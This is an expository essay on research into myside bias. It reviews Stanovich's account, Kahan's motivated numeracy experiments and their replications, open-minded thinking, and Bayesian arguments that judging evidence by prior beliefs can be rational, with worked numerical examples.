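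Suppose each grade has a reliability of 0.7 and the two correlate at 0.5. The bias score then has a reliability of only

(0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

If the bias score had a reliability of 0.4, a true correlation of 0.30 between ability and bias would appear as 0.30 × √0.4, or about 0.19, even if the ability test were perfectly reliable. A study of 80 students would probably fail to detect this correlation. If the two grades were uncorrelated, however, the bias score would be as reliable as the grades.

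According to *Myside bias*, Stanovich and West did not report a reliability for their score, so we don't know which of these cases is closer to the truth. Two facts suggest that unreliability can't explain the whole result. With more than 1,200 participants, a correlation of 0.19 would have been easy to detect. Their score was also related to the strength of students' opinions, which would be very unlikely if it were mostly noise. But the study could have missed a weaker effect of ability. A true correlation of 0.10 would have appeared as about 0.06, which is at the limit of what a sample of 1,200 can detect.

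*The Elusive Search for Individual Differences in Myside Thinking* (2022) reports that people who show a strong myside bias on one issue don't necessarily show it on another. This suggests that there may be no general trait of myside bias for intelligence to reduce. But unreliable scores could also produce this pattern. If each score has a reliability of 0.4, scores on two issues can't be expected to correlate at more than 0.4, even if each person is equally biased on every issue. A true correlation of 0.5 between issues would appear as 0.2. Researchers need to measure bias on each issue several times before they can say how far it is specific to the issue.

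### Bias or prior knowledge

Treating the two sides differently isn't always a mistake. In Quillette, Stanovich accepts that it is reasonable to judge new evidence partly by what one already knows. A scientist who sees a very surprising result should doubt the source if her expectation rested on good evidence. The experiments differ in how well they rule out this defence.

The findings on natural myside bias are the most open to the objection that groups can differ in their beliefs without being biased. Someone who thought that the invasion of Iraq had made Americans safer had a reason to vote for Bush, so voters would differ exactly as Stanovich and West found even if nobody had changed a belief to suit their vote. People who doubt that alcohol is dangerous may likewise drink more because of that doubt, and religious people may know more honest believers than other people do. A gap between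 smokers and non-smokers also doesn't show which group is further from the truth, though medical evidence answers that question for second-hand smoke.

Bias is harder to excuse in the experiments that used other methods. Perkins's students could think of arguments for the other side when an interviewer pressed them, so they hadn't left those arguments out through ignorance. When they later chose the two strongest arguments for the other side, about three quarters of their choices were arguments they had thought of only after prompting. In the abortion experiments, the experts' ratings make it hard to justify a large difference in grades, although experts may have opinions about abortion too.

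Knowledge could also hide an effect of intelligence. Suppose that two groups differ by 30 points, both among less able people and among more able people. Among the less able, 10 points are reasonable disagreement and 20 are bias. Among the more able, who have learned more that bears on their opinions, 20 points are reasonable disagreement and 10 are bias. The gap is the same even though the more able people are half as biased. The two effects are unlikely to cancel out so neatly on 15 issues and in several different tasks, but researchers would have to measure what people know to rule this out on any single issue.

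When researchers do measure knowledge, it sometimes predicts how much myside bias people show. *Reading Conflicting Socio-Scientific Issue Texts* describes students who read texts on both sides of a scientific controversy. Those with more prior knowledge divided their attention more evenly between the sides and afterwards gave a more balanced set of arguments. The study doesn't show that knowledge caused the balance, since students who like to hear both sides may also learn more about a topic.

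## Later tests: does ability reduce, leave or enlarge partisan bias?

In the experiments up to 2013, more able students favoured their own side about as much as the others did. Researchers have since tested larger and more varied groups, mostly on questions that divide political parties, and some have argued that ability makes the bias worse.

Many researchers expect ability to reduce partisan bias, because people who can follow the evidence have less need to fall back on what their side believes. Stanovich expects ability to make no difference unless something prompts people to put their opinions aside. Dan Kahan of Yale Law School expects ability to increase the bias, because more able people are better at finding support for their side.

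The table shows what each prediction would mean for problems with right answers, using invented percentages of people who answer correctly.

| | Right answer suits their side | Right answer doesn't | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less able people | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
| Abler people, if ability lessens bias | 70% | 65% | 5 points |
| Abler people, if it makes no difference | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
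| Abler people, if it enlarges bias | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

More able people do better overall under all three predictions, so higher scores alone can't show which one is right. Researchers have to test whether the partisan gap changes with ability.

Kahan argues that it can make sense for people to believe what their group believes. An ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but she may lose her friends' trust if she disagrees with them about it. If she reasons well, she has more ways to hold on to the group's belief. Kahan thinks this happens only with the few factual questions that have become signs of loyalty to a group. Americans of different parties agree, for example, that antibiotics work against bacterial infections.

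### The skin cream and the gun ban

In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017), Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested the idea on 1,111 American adults. Participants took a nine-question numeracy test and reported their party and ideology. Each then saw one table of made-up results. One version was about a new cream for skin rashes.

| | Rash got worse | Rash got better |
|---|---|---|
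| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Among people who used the cream, 223 of 298, or 75 percent, got worse. Among those who didn't, 107 of 128, or 84 percent, got worse, so people who used the cream were more likely to get better. Most people conclude that the cream makes rashes worse, because they compare 223 with 75, or 223 with 107, and overlook the difference in group size. In another version, the researchers swapped the column headings, so that the cream did harm but the same mistake made it seem to help.

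Other participants saw the same four numbers presented as results from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had risen and the number where it had fallen. The researchers again swapped the headings for some participants, so that the data supported the ban in one version and counted against it in the other.

Across all versions, 59 percent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than guessing. In the skin cream version, more numerate people did better whatever their politics, and 75 percent of the most numerate tenth were right. In the gun ban version, only 57 percent of that group were right, and numeracy helped mainly when the right answer suited the participant's politics.

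Kahan and his colleagues used a statistical model to estimate the partisan gap on the gun-ban problem. Among people who had answered three numeracy questions correctly, those whose side the data supported were 25 percentage points more likely to get the problem right than those whose side the data contradicted. Among people who had answered seven correctly, the gap was 45 points.

Kahan's explanation is that people check a first answer mainly when they dislike it. Suppose a numerate Democrat glances at the table and thinks it shows that gun bans increase crime. She doesn't want to believe this, so she works out the proportions and finds that the data show the opposite. If her mistaken first impression is instead that bans reduce crime, she stops there and gets the problem wrong. A less numerate Democrat also stops when she likes the first answer, but when she dislikes it, she may not be able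 to find the right one.

This explanation is compatible with Stanovich's model. He thinks ability helps once something has prompted a person to override her first answer, and an unwelcome answer could be such a prompt. If the explanation is right, Kahan's result means that ability can enlarge myside bias on problems with a tempting wrong answer.

The two gaps differ by 20 points, but the margin of error is 16 points either way, so the real difference could be as small as 4 points or as large as 36.

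### The replications

Ballarini and Sloman reported in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017) that they failed to replicate Kahan's result. They tested 66 students, almost none of them conservative, and gave each student several problems instead of one.

Kahan objected in emails that appear in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), a post on a statistics blog. He argued that a study with so few people, and so little variety in their numeracy and politics, couldn't test his result. He also said that readers were already treating the study as a failed replication. Ballarini agreed that they should have used a different word. Sloman stood by the claim because they had collected more data from each student and had found the opposite pattern, "not just random noise".

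Brandt (2017), in *Key Insight*, a guest post on Kahan's website, agreed with Kahan. Extra problems help researchers measure differences between problems, but numeracy and politics differ between people, so a study of them needs more people. A rough calculation shows how much this matters. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of participants. If it was 16 points with 1,111 people who solved one problem each, it would be

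16 × √(1,111/66) ≈ 66 points

with 66 people. Giving each student several problems would narrow this margin, but probably not enough to detect a difference of 20 points.

Kahan's defence doesn't work against the larger replications. Persson and colleagues (2021) tested about 3,000 people and preregistered the study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. By the same rough calculation, their margin of error would be about 10 points. *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (Yu and Opfer, 2024) reports that Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for numeracy to widen the partisan gap. Other researchers have classed Persson and colleagues' results as mixed.

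Kahan and Peters also argued that a proper test needs a sample that represents ordinary Americans. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) set out to meet this condition in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They first confirmed with one of the original authors that their planned survey panel was representative enough. They then gave 2,355 people a table with Kahan's numbers on one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxation.

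People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to get the right answer when it suited their politics, so they showed a partisan bias. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the answer suited them. On gun control, the topic Kahan had used, the partisan gap was 19 points among people below the median in numeracy and only 2 points among those above it, although numeracy's effect on the gap was not statistically significant. Taxation was the only topic on which the gap tended to grow with numeracy, as Kahan had found, and that effect wasn't significant either.

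Before their own study, Stagnaro and colleagues counted one independent replication, in an Australian sample, along with six failures and three mixed results. One of the failures, *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (Maguire, Persson and colleagues, 2022), found no sign that numeracy strengthened partisan bias about the pandemic.

### Different topics and easier tables

The effect of numeracy may depend on the topic. In *Motivated reasoning, fast and slow* (2021), Strömbäck, Andersson and colleagues gave similar tables to 1,211 Swedes. People who thought of themselves as Swedes rather than world citizens were 14 points less likely to see that crime had fallen in communities that took in refugees. People who put equality ahead of employers' free choice were 13 points less likely to see that companies with gender quotas had performed worse. More numerate people were less biased about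 refugees but more biased about quotas.

These results are hard to interpret because each table had only one version. The data never showed crime rising after refugees arrived, for example, so the researchers couldn't check whether people who felt moreSwedish would have done better than others when the right answer suited them. The researchers also tested the effect of deliberation by giving half the participants a 45-second limit for each problem, which made no difference to the bias. If deliberation causes or reduces partisan bias, hurrying people should have changed it, but the limit may have been too generous, since the median answer took only 56 seconds without one.

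*Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* (2024) distinguishes between judging evidence unevenly and tending to favour evidence that agrees with one's views, both of which researchers can call bias. More numerate people judged two fictitious climate studies less unevenly than others did, but the results were inconclusive on whether numeracy affected the tendency to favour the study they agreed with. Some of the unevenness is just error, which numeracy can reduce without reducing that tendency.

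If people fall back on their politics because the table is hard to read, an easier table should reduce the bias. Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, using a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affects support for Islamic extremism. Participants answered once, then saw the same table again with help. Telling participants how to do the calculation reduced the bias only slightly, but adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

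In Stanovich's terms, the instructions supplied the missing mindware, while the percentages also removed most of the effort. The larger improvement with the percentages suggests that many people had been unwilling to do the calculation even when they knew how. But in most of the replications, people who find calculation easy were no less biased, which is surprising if effort matters so much. Perhaps the original table takes enough work to put off numerate people too.

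### What partisans already believe

Even if Kahan's result had replicated well, it wouldn't have shown that loyalty to a group was the cause. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand's *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning* (2020) explains that partisans differ in what they already believe about the facts as well as in what they want to be true, and either difference can affect how they judge new evidence. Researchers can randomly assign the table a person reads, but not her party or her beliefs. Their *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2021) also argues that the usual experiments often can't support conclusions about political motives.

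Suppose a study reports that gun bans increase crime. Before reading it, Ann puts the chance that they do at 80 percent and Ben puts it at 20 percent. Neither cares which is true. Both think the study is as likely to be sound as flawed, that a sound study gets the right answer 90 percent of the time, and that a flawed one gets it 50 percent of the time.

If the study is sound, the probability that it reports an increase is, for Ann,

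0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

and for Ben,

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

If the study is flawed, the probability is 0.5 for both. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the study is sound is now

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.5) ≈ 0.60

for Ann and

0.26 / (0.26 + 0.5) ≈ 0.34

for Ben. Ann rates the study much more highly than Ben does, although both have reasoned correctly. A researcher who knew only that Ann was a Republican and Ben a Democrat might conclude that they were both defending their parties.

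Firmer beliefs increase the disagreement. If Ann had begun at 95 percent and Ben at 5 percent, their ratings would have been 63 and 22 percent. More able people may hold firmer beliefs because they have read more about politics, or they may rely more on their beliefs when they assess a study. Either way, they would disagree more than other people without being more loyal to their parties.

Looking at how people change their minds is one way to separate the effects of beliefs from those of motives. Ben doubts the study, but he should still raise his estimate that its conclusion is true from 20 percent to about 37 percent. If he doesn't raise it at all, his prior belief can't be the reason. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand compared people's changes of mind with this kind of standard in *Bayesian or biased?* According to Strömbäck and colleagues, people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test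 came closer to the unbiased standard.

The example of Ann and Ben doesn't apply directly to Kahan's experiment, which asked people what the data showed, not whether they believed it. The proportions are 75 and 84 percent whatever anyone thinks about guns. But people's expectations can affect whether they work out the proportions. An accountant who expects a profit and sees a loss will check the figures again, even if she has no stake in the company.

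To test this explanation, Yu and Opfer asked 1,000 American adults what effect they expected gun control or an imaginary new skin cream to have before showing them the data. Numeracy widened the gap between people whose expectations the data confirmed and people whose expectations it contradicted, but not the gap between liberals and conservatives. It had this effect for gun control and also for the skin cream, where party loyalty can't explain the bias.

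This result needs confirmation, since Yu and Opfer hadn't planned the analysis in advance. Their participants also did no better than chance overall, and the more numerate ones did worse than others whenever the right answer was that crime or rashes had decreased. This is strange for people who are good with numbers, and suggests that many of them weren't working out the proportions.

Stagnaro and colleagues also measured prior beliefs, but found a different result with a larger and more representative sample. People were about 8 points more likely to be right when the answer suited their politics, and a further 6 points more likely when it matched what they already believed. Numeracy didn't significantly change either figure. Political identity therefore seems to have some effect beyond the beliefs the researchers measured, but ability doesn't seem to strengthen it.

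### Fallacies, false statements and flawed studies

Other recent studies have tested partisan bias without a table of numbers. In *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024) asked 1,325 Finns to rate 50 fallacious arguments about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One argument was that cannabis should be legal because many people who abuse harder drugs would then switch to it. The researchers told participants to be objective and consider only how well each claim was justified.

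People favoured their own side anyway. The more they supported legal cannabis, the higher they rated the fallacies for it (a correlation of 0.38) and the lower they rated the fallacies against it (−0.60). People with better scientific reasoning gave the fallacies lower ratings overall (−0.39), as did people who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (−0.38) and cognitive reflection (−0.29).

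Those overall correlations don't show that abler or more open-minded people were less biased. Open-minded people gave lower ratings than others to fallacies against genetically modified food (−0.38) but not to fallacies in favour of it (0.04). They may have been better at spotting bad arguments, or just more in favour of the food.

Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, used signal detection theory to separate skill (how well people can tell true statements from false ones) from bias (how readily they accept statements in general). Myside bias is then a greater readiness to accept statements that suit one's own side, whether or not they are true.

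Suppose two Democrats accept these percentages of the statements they read.

| | First Democrat | Second Democrat |
|---|---|---|
| True statements that favour Democrats | 80% | 90% |
| False statements that favour Democrats | 40% | 30% |
| True statements that favour Republicans | 60% | 70% |
| False statements that favour Republicans | 20% | 10% |

The second Democrat is better at telling true from false, because she accepts true statements 60 percentage points more often than false ones, compared with 40 points for the first. She also believes fewer false statements about either party. But if there are equal numbers of true and false statements, both women accept statements that favour Democrats 20 points more often than statements that favour Republicans, so they are equally biased by this simple measure.

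Hubeny and colleagues ran two preregistered studies, one on political statements and one on statements about COVID-19 vaccines. In both, people who scored higher on cognitive reflection and actively open-minded thinking were better at telling true statements from false ones. The researchers had predicted that open-minded people would also show less myside bias, but they found no robust link between myside bias and any of the 15 traits measured. They aimed for only about 250 participants in the political study, so a correlation weaker than about 0.12 would not have been statistically significant. As in the earlier experiments, noise in the bias scores could also have obscured a modest relationship.

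In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people in the UK rate a total of 4,963 news messages. They also measured participants' cognitive reflection and inhibitory control (the ability to hold back a response), which is close to what Stanovich means by the capacity for override. Both probably had at most a small association with bias. On political topics, greater reflection was more likely to go with less bias than with more, while the results for inhibitory control were inconclusive.

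Kahan's idea also suggests that able people might notice a study's flaws but mention them only when they dislike its conclusion. *Do individuals selectively apply their scientific reasoning ability* (2026) tests this in two preregistered experiments, in which people communicated about flawed scientific evidence that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. People who were better at evaluating evidence were generally more accurate and open about its quality. They still favoured their own beliefs in what they communicated, but no more than less able people did.

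### Which prediction fits best

The evidence is weakest for Kahan's prediction that ability enlarges partisan bias. It rests mainly on one imprecise estimate, and larger samples and experiments with other tasks have generally not confirmed it. Ability may still enlarge the bias on particular topics, such as gender quotas in Sweden. But when researchers test many topics, a few results will show ability enlarging the bias and a few will show it reducing the bias by chance, and nobody has yet explained why ability should affect bias about quotas differently from bias about refugees.

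Stanovich's prediction best fits the results for reading tables, judging possible misinformation and communicating about flawed studies. In the best tests of each, more able people were more accurate but about as biased as others. Ability may still reduce bias slightly, especially for political news, where Borghi and colleagues found signs of a reduction. Their study and the one by Hubeny and colleagues were too small to distinguish a slight reduction from none.

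The gain in accuracy matters in practice because an abler partisan will believe fewer false things, even if she favours her own side as much as anyone else does. But this gain is possible only when a question has a right answer. Most of these experiments used such questions, so they provide less evidence about how abler people judge arguments over abortion or other questions of value, where greater accuracy can't make up for a bias.

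## Why myside bias resists ability and open-mindedness, and whether it is irrational

People who score high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) do better on almost every kind of bias problem, but they seem to show as much myside bias as anyone else. Stanovich and Toplak call this disconcerting, because looking for evidence against one's own view is central to Baron's definition of open-minded thinking. They quote the blogger Scott Alexander's joke that of the fifty or so known biases, "forty-nine are cute quirks, and one is destroying civilization". That one is our tendency to read evidence as confirming what we already believe. Although they don't accept that the other forty-nine are harmless, they admit that AOT scales predict most of those but not the important one.

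In the 2003 experiment, students wrote arguments about organ sales and tuition fees. How far they favoured their own side was unrelated to actively open-minded thinking (AOT), dogmatism or the enjoyment of effortful thought. In 2007, Macpherson and Stanovich compared AOT and enjoyment of thought with myside bias in two tasks, producing arguments and evaluating evidence. None of the four correlations was significant. Thinking dispositions also made a negligible difference to the bias when students graded other people's arguments or responded to statements relevant to their own situation.

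*Stepping Outside the Echo Chamber* (2022), however, reports that people with more intellectual humility, the readiness to admit that one might be wrong, showed less political myside bias in two community samples of 498 and 477 people. This counts against the idea that no disposition helps, though it doesn't directly contradict the other results, because humility is not the same as actively open-minded thinking (AOT).

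### Open-mindedness and climate change

In 2016, Kahan and Corbin even found that liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores. Kahan and Corbin suggested that people use the abilities behind open-minded thinking to defend the positions they favour.

Baron (2017), in *Comment on Kahan and Corbin*, replied that this conclusion contradicts the definition of AOT. He thinks part of the result is probably a floor effect, which can occur when one group's answers are already near the bottom of the scale. Suppose that among people with low AOT scores, 50 percent of liberals and 5 percent of conservatives accept that humans are warming the climate, and that a high score doubles the odds in both groups. Among high scorers, the figures will be about 67 and 10 percent. The gap grows from 45 to 57 points, even though acceptance rises with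 open-mindedness in both groups.

Baron also suggests that open-mindedness may mainly affect which political side people join. If open-minded people tend to become liberals, and liberals tend to accept climate science, comparing people within each political group will hide much of the benefit of open-mindedness.

Studies from Stenhouse's laboratory did not find that AOT increased or reduced disagreement about climate change. In a follow-up where people rated the strength of arguments, AOT was again unrelated to myside bias. The claim that open-mindedness polarizes people therefore has little support, and two laboratories have found that it doesn't protect them from myside bias.

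### Testable beliefs, distal beliefs and convictions

Stanovich and Toplak think the explanation lies in the kind of belief involved. They draw on the psychologist Robert Abelson, who distinguished testable beliefs from distal ones. People can check a testable belief, such as that roses are red, by looking or by asking experts. Neither method can settle a distal belief, such as that drug companies make excessive profits.

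Many distal beliefs express a person's values, and such beliefs easily become what Abelson called convictions. People are emotionally committed to their convictions, think about them often and treat them as part of who they are. Some convictions involve protected values, which people refuse to trade for money or anything else. Even the suggestion of a trade can make them angry.

Stanovich and Toplak illustrate the difference between ordinary beliefs and convictions with an imaginary planet, Zircan, which is just like Earth except that its roses are always brown. A visitor would accept that the roses are brown. But if the inhabitants told her that left-handed people are morally inferior, she would argue with them, because her belief in people's equal moral worth is a conviction.

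On this account, open-minded people can set aside what they know about roses to judge whether an argument is valid, but setting aside a conviction takes far more detachment. That would explain why AOT predicts belief bias but not myside bias.

But a testable belief can still matter deeply to the person who holds it. Whether second-hand smoke is harmful is a medical question, yet smokers and non-smokers answered it differently. The strength of the commitment therefore seems to matter more than whether the belief can be tested. The students in the 2003 experiment probably didn't hold deep convictions about tuition fees, yet AOT didn't predict their bias either. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to measure how committed people are to each opinion and see whether AOT reduces bias on the opinions they hold lightly.

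### When nothing seems to be wrong

Another possibility is that people never notice a conflict. On the Linda problem, many people have some sense that two answers conflict, and open-minded people may be more willing to act on it. A smoker who disagrees with a claim that second-hand smoke is dangerous has no second answer in mind. Ball and Richardson (2025), in *Metareasoning*, describe a similar pattern in research on tricky reasoning problems, where people who get them wrong are especially overconfident because they generally don't realise there is an alternative.

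This explanation fits natural myside bias well, but it is less convincing for the experiments on abortion. Students in those experiments read arguments for both sides, so they must have known there was another view. Stanovich and Toplak suggest, however, that a conviction may overwhelm people even when they are aware of the alternative.

### Beliefs that carry the bias

Stanovich's most radical explanation is that myside bias depends more on the belief than on the person. The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example* describes the main evidence, which comes from the same 2003 experiment. The 112 students showed a bias on all three issues, but those with a large bias on one issue did not tend to have a large bias on the others. The issues also differed in how much bias they produced.

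However, this comparison would make issues look more consistent than people even if both mattered equally. An issue's average bias comes from 112 students, so most of the random noise cancels out, while a student's bias on an issue comes from a single list of arguments. If the noise is independent from student to student, one student's score contains about √112, or 10.6, times as much noise as the average.

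If Stanovich is right, the reflective mind explains less about myside bias than it does elsewhere in his model. A general disposition to stop and reconsider should show up across issues. Myside bias would instead have more in common with contaminated mindware, where the problem comes from what a person has learned. Stanovich therefore turns to memetics and suggests that some beliefs are better than others at repelling contrary ideas.

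The philosopher Neil Levy rejects this part of the theory in a 2021 review of *The Bias That Divides Us*, which The Wright Initiative reprints. He thinks memes add nothing to the distinction between testable and distal beliefs, and he can't imagine how a set of beliefs could keep out competing ones except through myside bias, which is what Stanovich wants to explain. Levy seems to be right about ordinary political opinions, such as views on the minimum wage, because few people are threatened with punishment for doubting them. But his objection is too strong for some beliefs, because such a threat can keep people from considering alternatives without any prior bias.

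The effect of education is also unclear. In Quillette, Stanovich wrote that myside bias is uncorrelated with educational level. Yet in the 2003 experiment, students further into their degrees showed less of it, even after the researchers controlled for age and cognitive ability. Universities may teach students to write balanced arguments, or students who argue one-sidedly may drop out more often.

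### Exempting one's own commitments

Baron's simpler explanation is that someone who endorses the standards of open-minded thinking may follow them in most areas of life but "have gaps" on subjects where she is strongly committed. For example, a judge might weigh evidence carefully in court but never do so about her own church.

Some of these gaps may be deliberate. Cusimano and Lombrozo, in *Reconciling scientific and commonsense values to improve reasoning*, review evidence that people differ in how far they accept scientific norms such as impartiality. Someone who puts loyalty ahead of impartiality on a particular subject isn't violating her own standards.

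The AOT scale that Stanovich and Toplak recommend does include an item meant to detect such exemptions. Respondents score lower if they agree that some opinions matter too much to give up, however strong the case against them. But people may not recognise that they protect any of their own opinions in this way.

Baron's and Stanovich's explanations predict much the same results in existing experiments, because most of those experiments involve subjects people care about. Both imply that AOT scores will be least informative about politics, where researchers most want to use them.

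### Knowledge projection

Stanovich now thinks psychologists were wrong to list myside bias among the errors of reasoning, as they did for decades without much discussion. He argues that it is often reasonable to judge new evidence by what one already knows, which he calls knowledge projection.

Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020) gives the example of a friend living near Berkeley who says she saw a coyote by her house. The listener believes her because coyotes live in the nearby hills. If she reported a polar bear instead, he would assume she was lying, mistaken or hallucinating.

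Suppose that on any given night the odds of a coyote passing her house are 1 to 19, and the odds of a polar bear are 1 to 10 million. If either animal passes, she reports it 90 percent of the time. If it doesn't, there is still a 0.1 percent chance that she reports it. The likelihood ratio is the same for both reports:

0.9 / 0.001 = 900

By Bayes' theorem, the odds of a coyote rise to 900 to 19, or about 47 to 1, and those of a polar bear to 900 to 10 million, or about 1 to 11,000. The listener is right to believe the coyote report and dismiss the polar bear report, although both come from the same witness and are equally good evidence.

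Levy points out that knowledge projection can also widen disagreements. One person might be 99 percent sure of a claim and another 50 percent sure when both learn something that is four times as likely if the claim is false. The first person's confidence should fall to 96 percent and the second's to 20 percent. The gap between them then grows from 49 to 76 points, although neither has made a mistake.

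### Where the prior belief came from

Stanovich thinks knowledge projection is justified only if the prior belief rests on evidence. If that belief is a conviction absorbed from family or a political party, projecting it onto new evidence just protects it.

To see why this matters, compare two groups of 100 people who are all 90 percent sure of their answers to various yes-or-no questions. People in the first group have formed their beliefs from good evidence, and 90 of them are right. People in the second group hold convictions unrelated to the truth, and 50 of them are right. Each person then reads a study that has an 80 percent chance of being correct. If the study contradicts her, the odds that she is right should fall from 9 to 1 to

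9 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 2.25

to 1, which means that she should now be 69 percent sure.

| | Beliefs from evidence | Convictions |
|---|---|---|
| Right before reading the study | 90 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Read a study that contradicts them | 26 | 50 |
| Right, among those 26 or 50 | 18 (69%) | 10 (20%) |
| How sure those people are | 69% | 69% |

Both groups have applied Bayes' theorem perfectly. But people in the second group who read a contrary study are 69 percent sure of beliefs that are right only 20 percent of the time. Their certainty is unwarranted because of the prior probabilities they started with, and better reasoning about the study wouldn't have helped them.

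Stanovich recommends that people who recognise a belief as a conviction start again from a probability of 0.5. In this example, the second group would then accept whatever the study found, and 80 of them would be right instead of 50. If the first group did the same, the number who were right would fall from 90 to 80. The advice therefore depends on people being able to tell the two kinds of belief apart, but both groups feel equally sure.

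It is also hard to apply to many political questions. A minimum wage might increase employment, reduce it or leave it unchanged, and these three outcomes can't all have a probability of 0.5. If the question is whether the state should spend more on mental health, it isn't clear what a probability would measure.

### Levy's objections

In a review, Levy argues that Stanovich never clearly explains what makes a prior belief honest. Stanovich seems to equate honest priors with testable beliefs, and convictions with distal ones, but Levy replies that science depends on value judgments too. For example, researchers testing a drug have to decide whether it is worse to approve a useless treatment or to reject a good one.

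Levy also sees a regress. A person may have revised a belief many times in the light of evidence, but she began with expectations that came from her upbringing and human nature. If a justified prior must rest entirely on evidence, nobody has one. Levy suggests Stanovich could reply that enough good evidence will bring people with very different starting points close to the truth. Evidence corrects testable beliefs in this way but may not correct convictions. The reply seems sound, but it makes the distinction between testable beliefs and convictions a matter of degree.

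Levy's main objection is that learning from one's group is a way of getting evidence. If 28 children independently add up a column of numbers and all get 944, an adult who got 945 should doubt her answer, even if she is better at maths than any of them. Levy thinks that political leaders can also provide evidence, because they share their supporters' values and have access to experts, and because other party members would probably object if they said something implausible. A voter who knows little about a subject therefore does better, by her own standards, to adopt her party's view than to remain agnostic or do her own research.

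Stanovich anticipates part of this in his book. He argues that parties combine unrelated positions for electoral reasons, so one party is very unlikely to be right about everything. Levy agrees, but says that a voter can't tell which of her party's positions are wrong, and that following misleading evidence can be rational.

Levy's argument supports less confidence than partisans usually have. If one party is right on 60 percent of the yes-or-no questions that divide it from its rival, the rival is right on only 40 percent. Voters on both sides may have good reasons to trust their leaders, but at least one side would do no worse by tossing a coin. Even the better party's voters could justify only 60 percent confidence on a typical question. The 28 children are also more persuasive than 28 politicians because the children worked independently.

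Stanovich answered Levy in *A Rational Disagreement about Myside Bias*, and the two exchanged further replies in the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective. According to Levy, Stanovich accused him of misreading the book at several points, and Levy thought Stanovich had misread the review. Stanovich later wrote that they agreed on many things but emphasised different ones. The philosophers Robert Simpson and Toby Handfield have criticised Levy's wider view, arguing that he confuses responding rationally to evidence with whatever helps a group to reach the truth. Levy (2025) replies to them in *Being Rational about Radical Environmentalism*.

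Psychologists have had a similar dispute about the experiments. Ditto, Clark and colleagues combined many studies and found similar levels of partisan bias in liberals and conservatives. Baron and the psychologist John Jost objected that the studies measured rational Bayesian updating, not bias. Ditto and colleagues replied that they had chosen the studies least open to this objection, and that most scientists and laypeople would call the results bias. The appeal to what most people would call bias is weak, since they might also call it bias to believe in the coyote and not the polar bear.

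### Educated elites

*The Bias That Divides Us* is especially critical of highly intelligent, well-educated people, whom Stanovich calls cognitive elites. In a passage reproduced in *Myside bias*, he argues that they are used to being less biased than others, which they are for most biases, and wrongly assume that the same is true of their politics. He says that if they are also committed to an ideology, they will be "even less likely than the average person" to realise that their views came from their social groups and temperament.

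The evidence for this claim is weaker than its wording suggests. Studies show that ability does not reduce myside bias, but the link between ability and the bias blind spot is weak, and not every study has found it. Intelligent people may have little insight into where their politics came from, but nobody has shown that they have much less insight than other people.

Stanovich also told Beautiful Minds that educated people mistake value conflicts for ignorance on the other side. For example, higher fuel taxes reduce pollution but restrict poorer drivers more than rich ones. Two people can know this and still disagree about the tax because they care about different things. He made a similar point about inequality in the United States, where a policy that narrows the gap between the middle and the poor may widen the gap between the rich and the middle.

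This is a useful warning, although many political disputes involve facts as well as values. It also limits how much myside bias can explain. If two people disagree only because their values differ, neither has necessarily mishandled any evidence.

Levy accepts Stanovich's argument that there is no strong evidence of greater psychological bias among conservatives. He is more critical of the final chapter, in which Stanovich attacks identity politics and advises elites to stop adopting their party's positions wholesale. Levy thinks the chapter relies on polemical writers whom experts regard as very poor sources, making the book an example of the bias it describes. He adds, in keeping with his own theory, that Stanovich may have been rational to trust those writers.

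### Bias alongside good thinking

Some recent evidence suggests that careful thinkers show more myside bias than others. In three studies reported in *Myside Bias Can be a Sign of Good Thinking* (Han, Jayawickreme and Fleeson, 2025), people who scored high on intellectual virtues, intellectual humility, actively open-minded thinking (AOT) and enjoyment of thought showed a stronger myside bias but evaluated arguments for their own side more accurately. Han and colleagues suggest that the bias can come from having already thought an issue through in light of one's values.

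The two findings may be connected. Suppose one argument from each side deserves 7 out of 10. A careless reader gives both a 5. A more thoughtful reader gives her own side's argument a 7 and the other side's a 5. Her bias score is 2 and the careless reader's is 0, although she misjudged one argument and he misjudged both. She still underrates the opposing argument as much as he does, so the result doesn't show that her opinion is well founded. The result also conflicts with the 2022 finding that humble people are less biased, and it is too early to say which will hold up.

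### The belief commons

Another defence of myside bias is that a belief can benefit the person who holds it. Kahan, for example, argues that people keep their friends by sharing their group's beliefs. In a town of 10,000 people voting on a flood barrier that would save each of them $1,000, a resident might have a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the vote. Finding out the truth would then be worth about ten cents to her, and she could easily lose more by quarrelling with friends who oppose the barrier. But if everyone reasons this way, the town may reject the barrier, and each resident would then lose $1,000.

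Steven Pinker calls this the "Tragedy of the Belief Commons", after the herders who each gain by grazing one more animal on shared land until together they ruin it. The argument shows at most that the resident's belief is instrumentally rational. It gives her no evidence about the barrier, so any certainty she has about it remains unwarranted. She might also keep her friends just by staying quiet.

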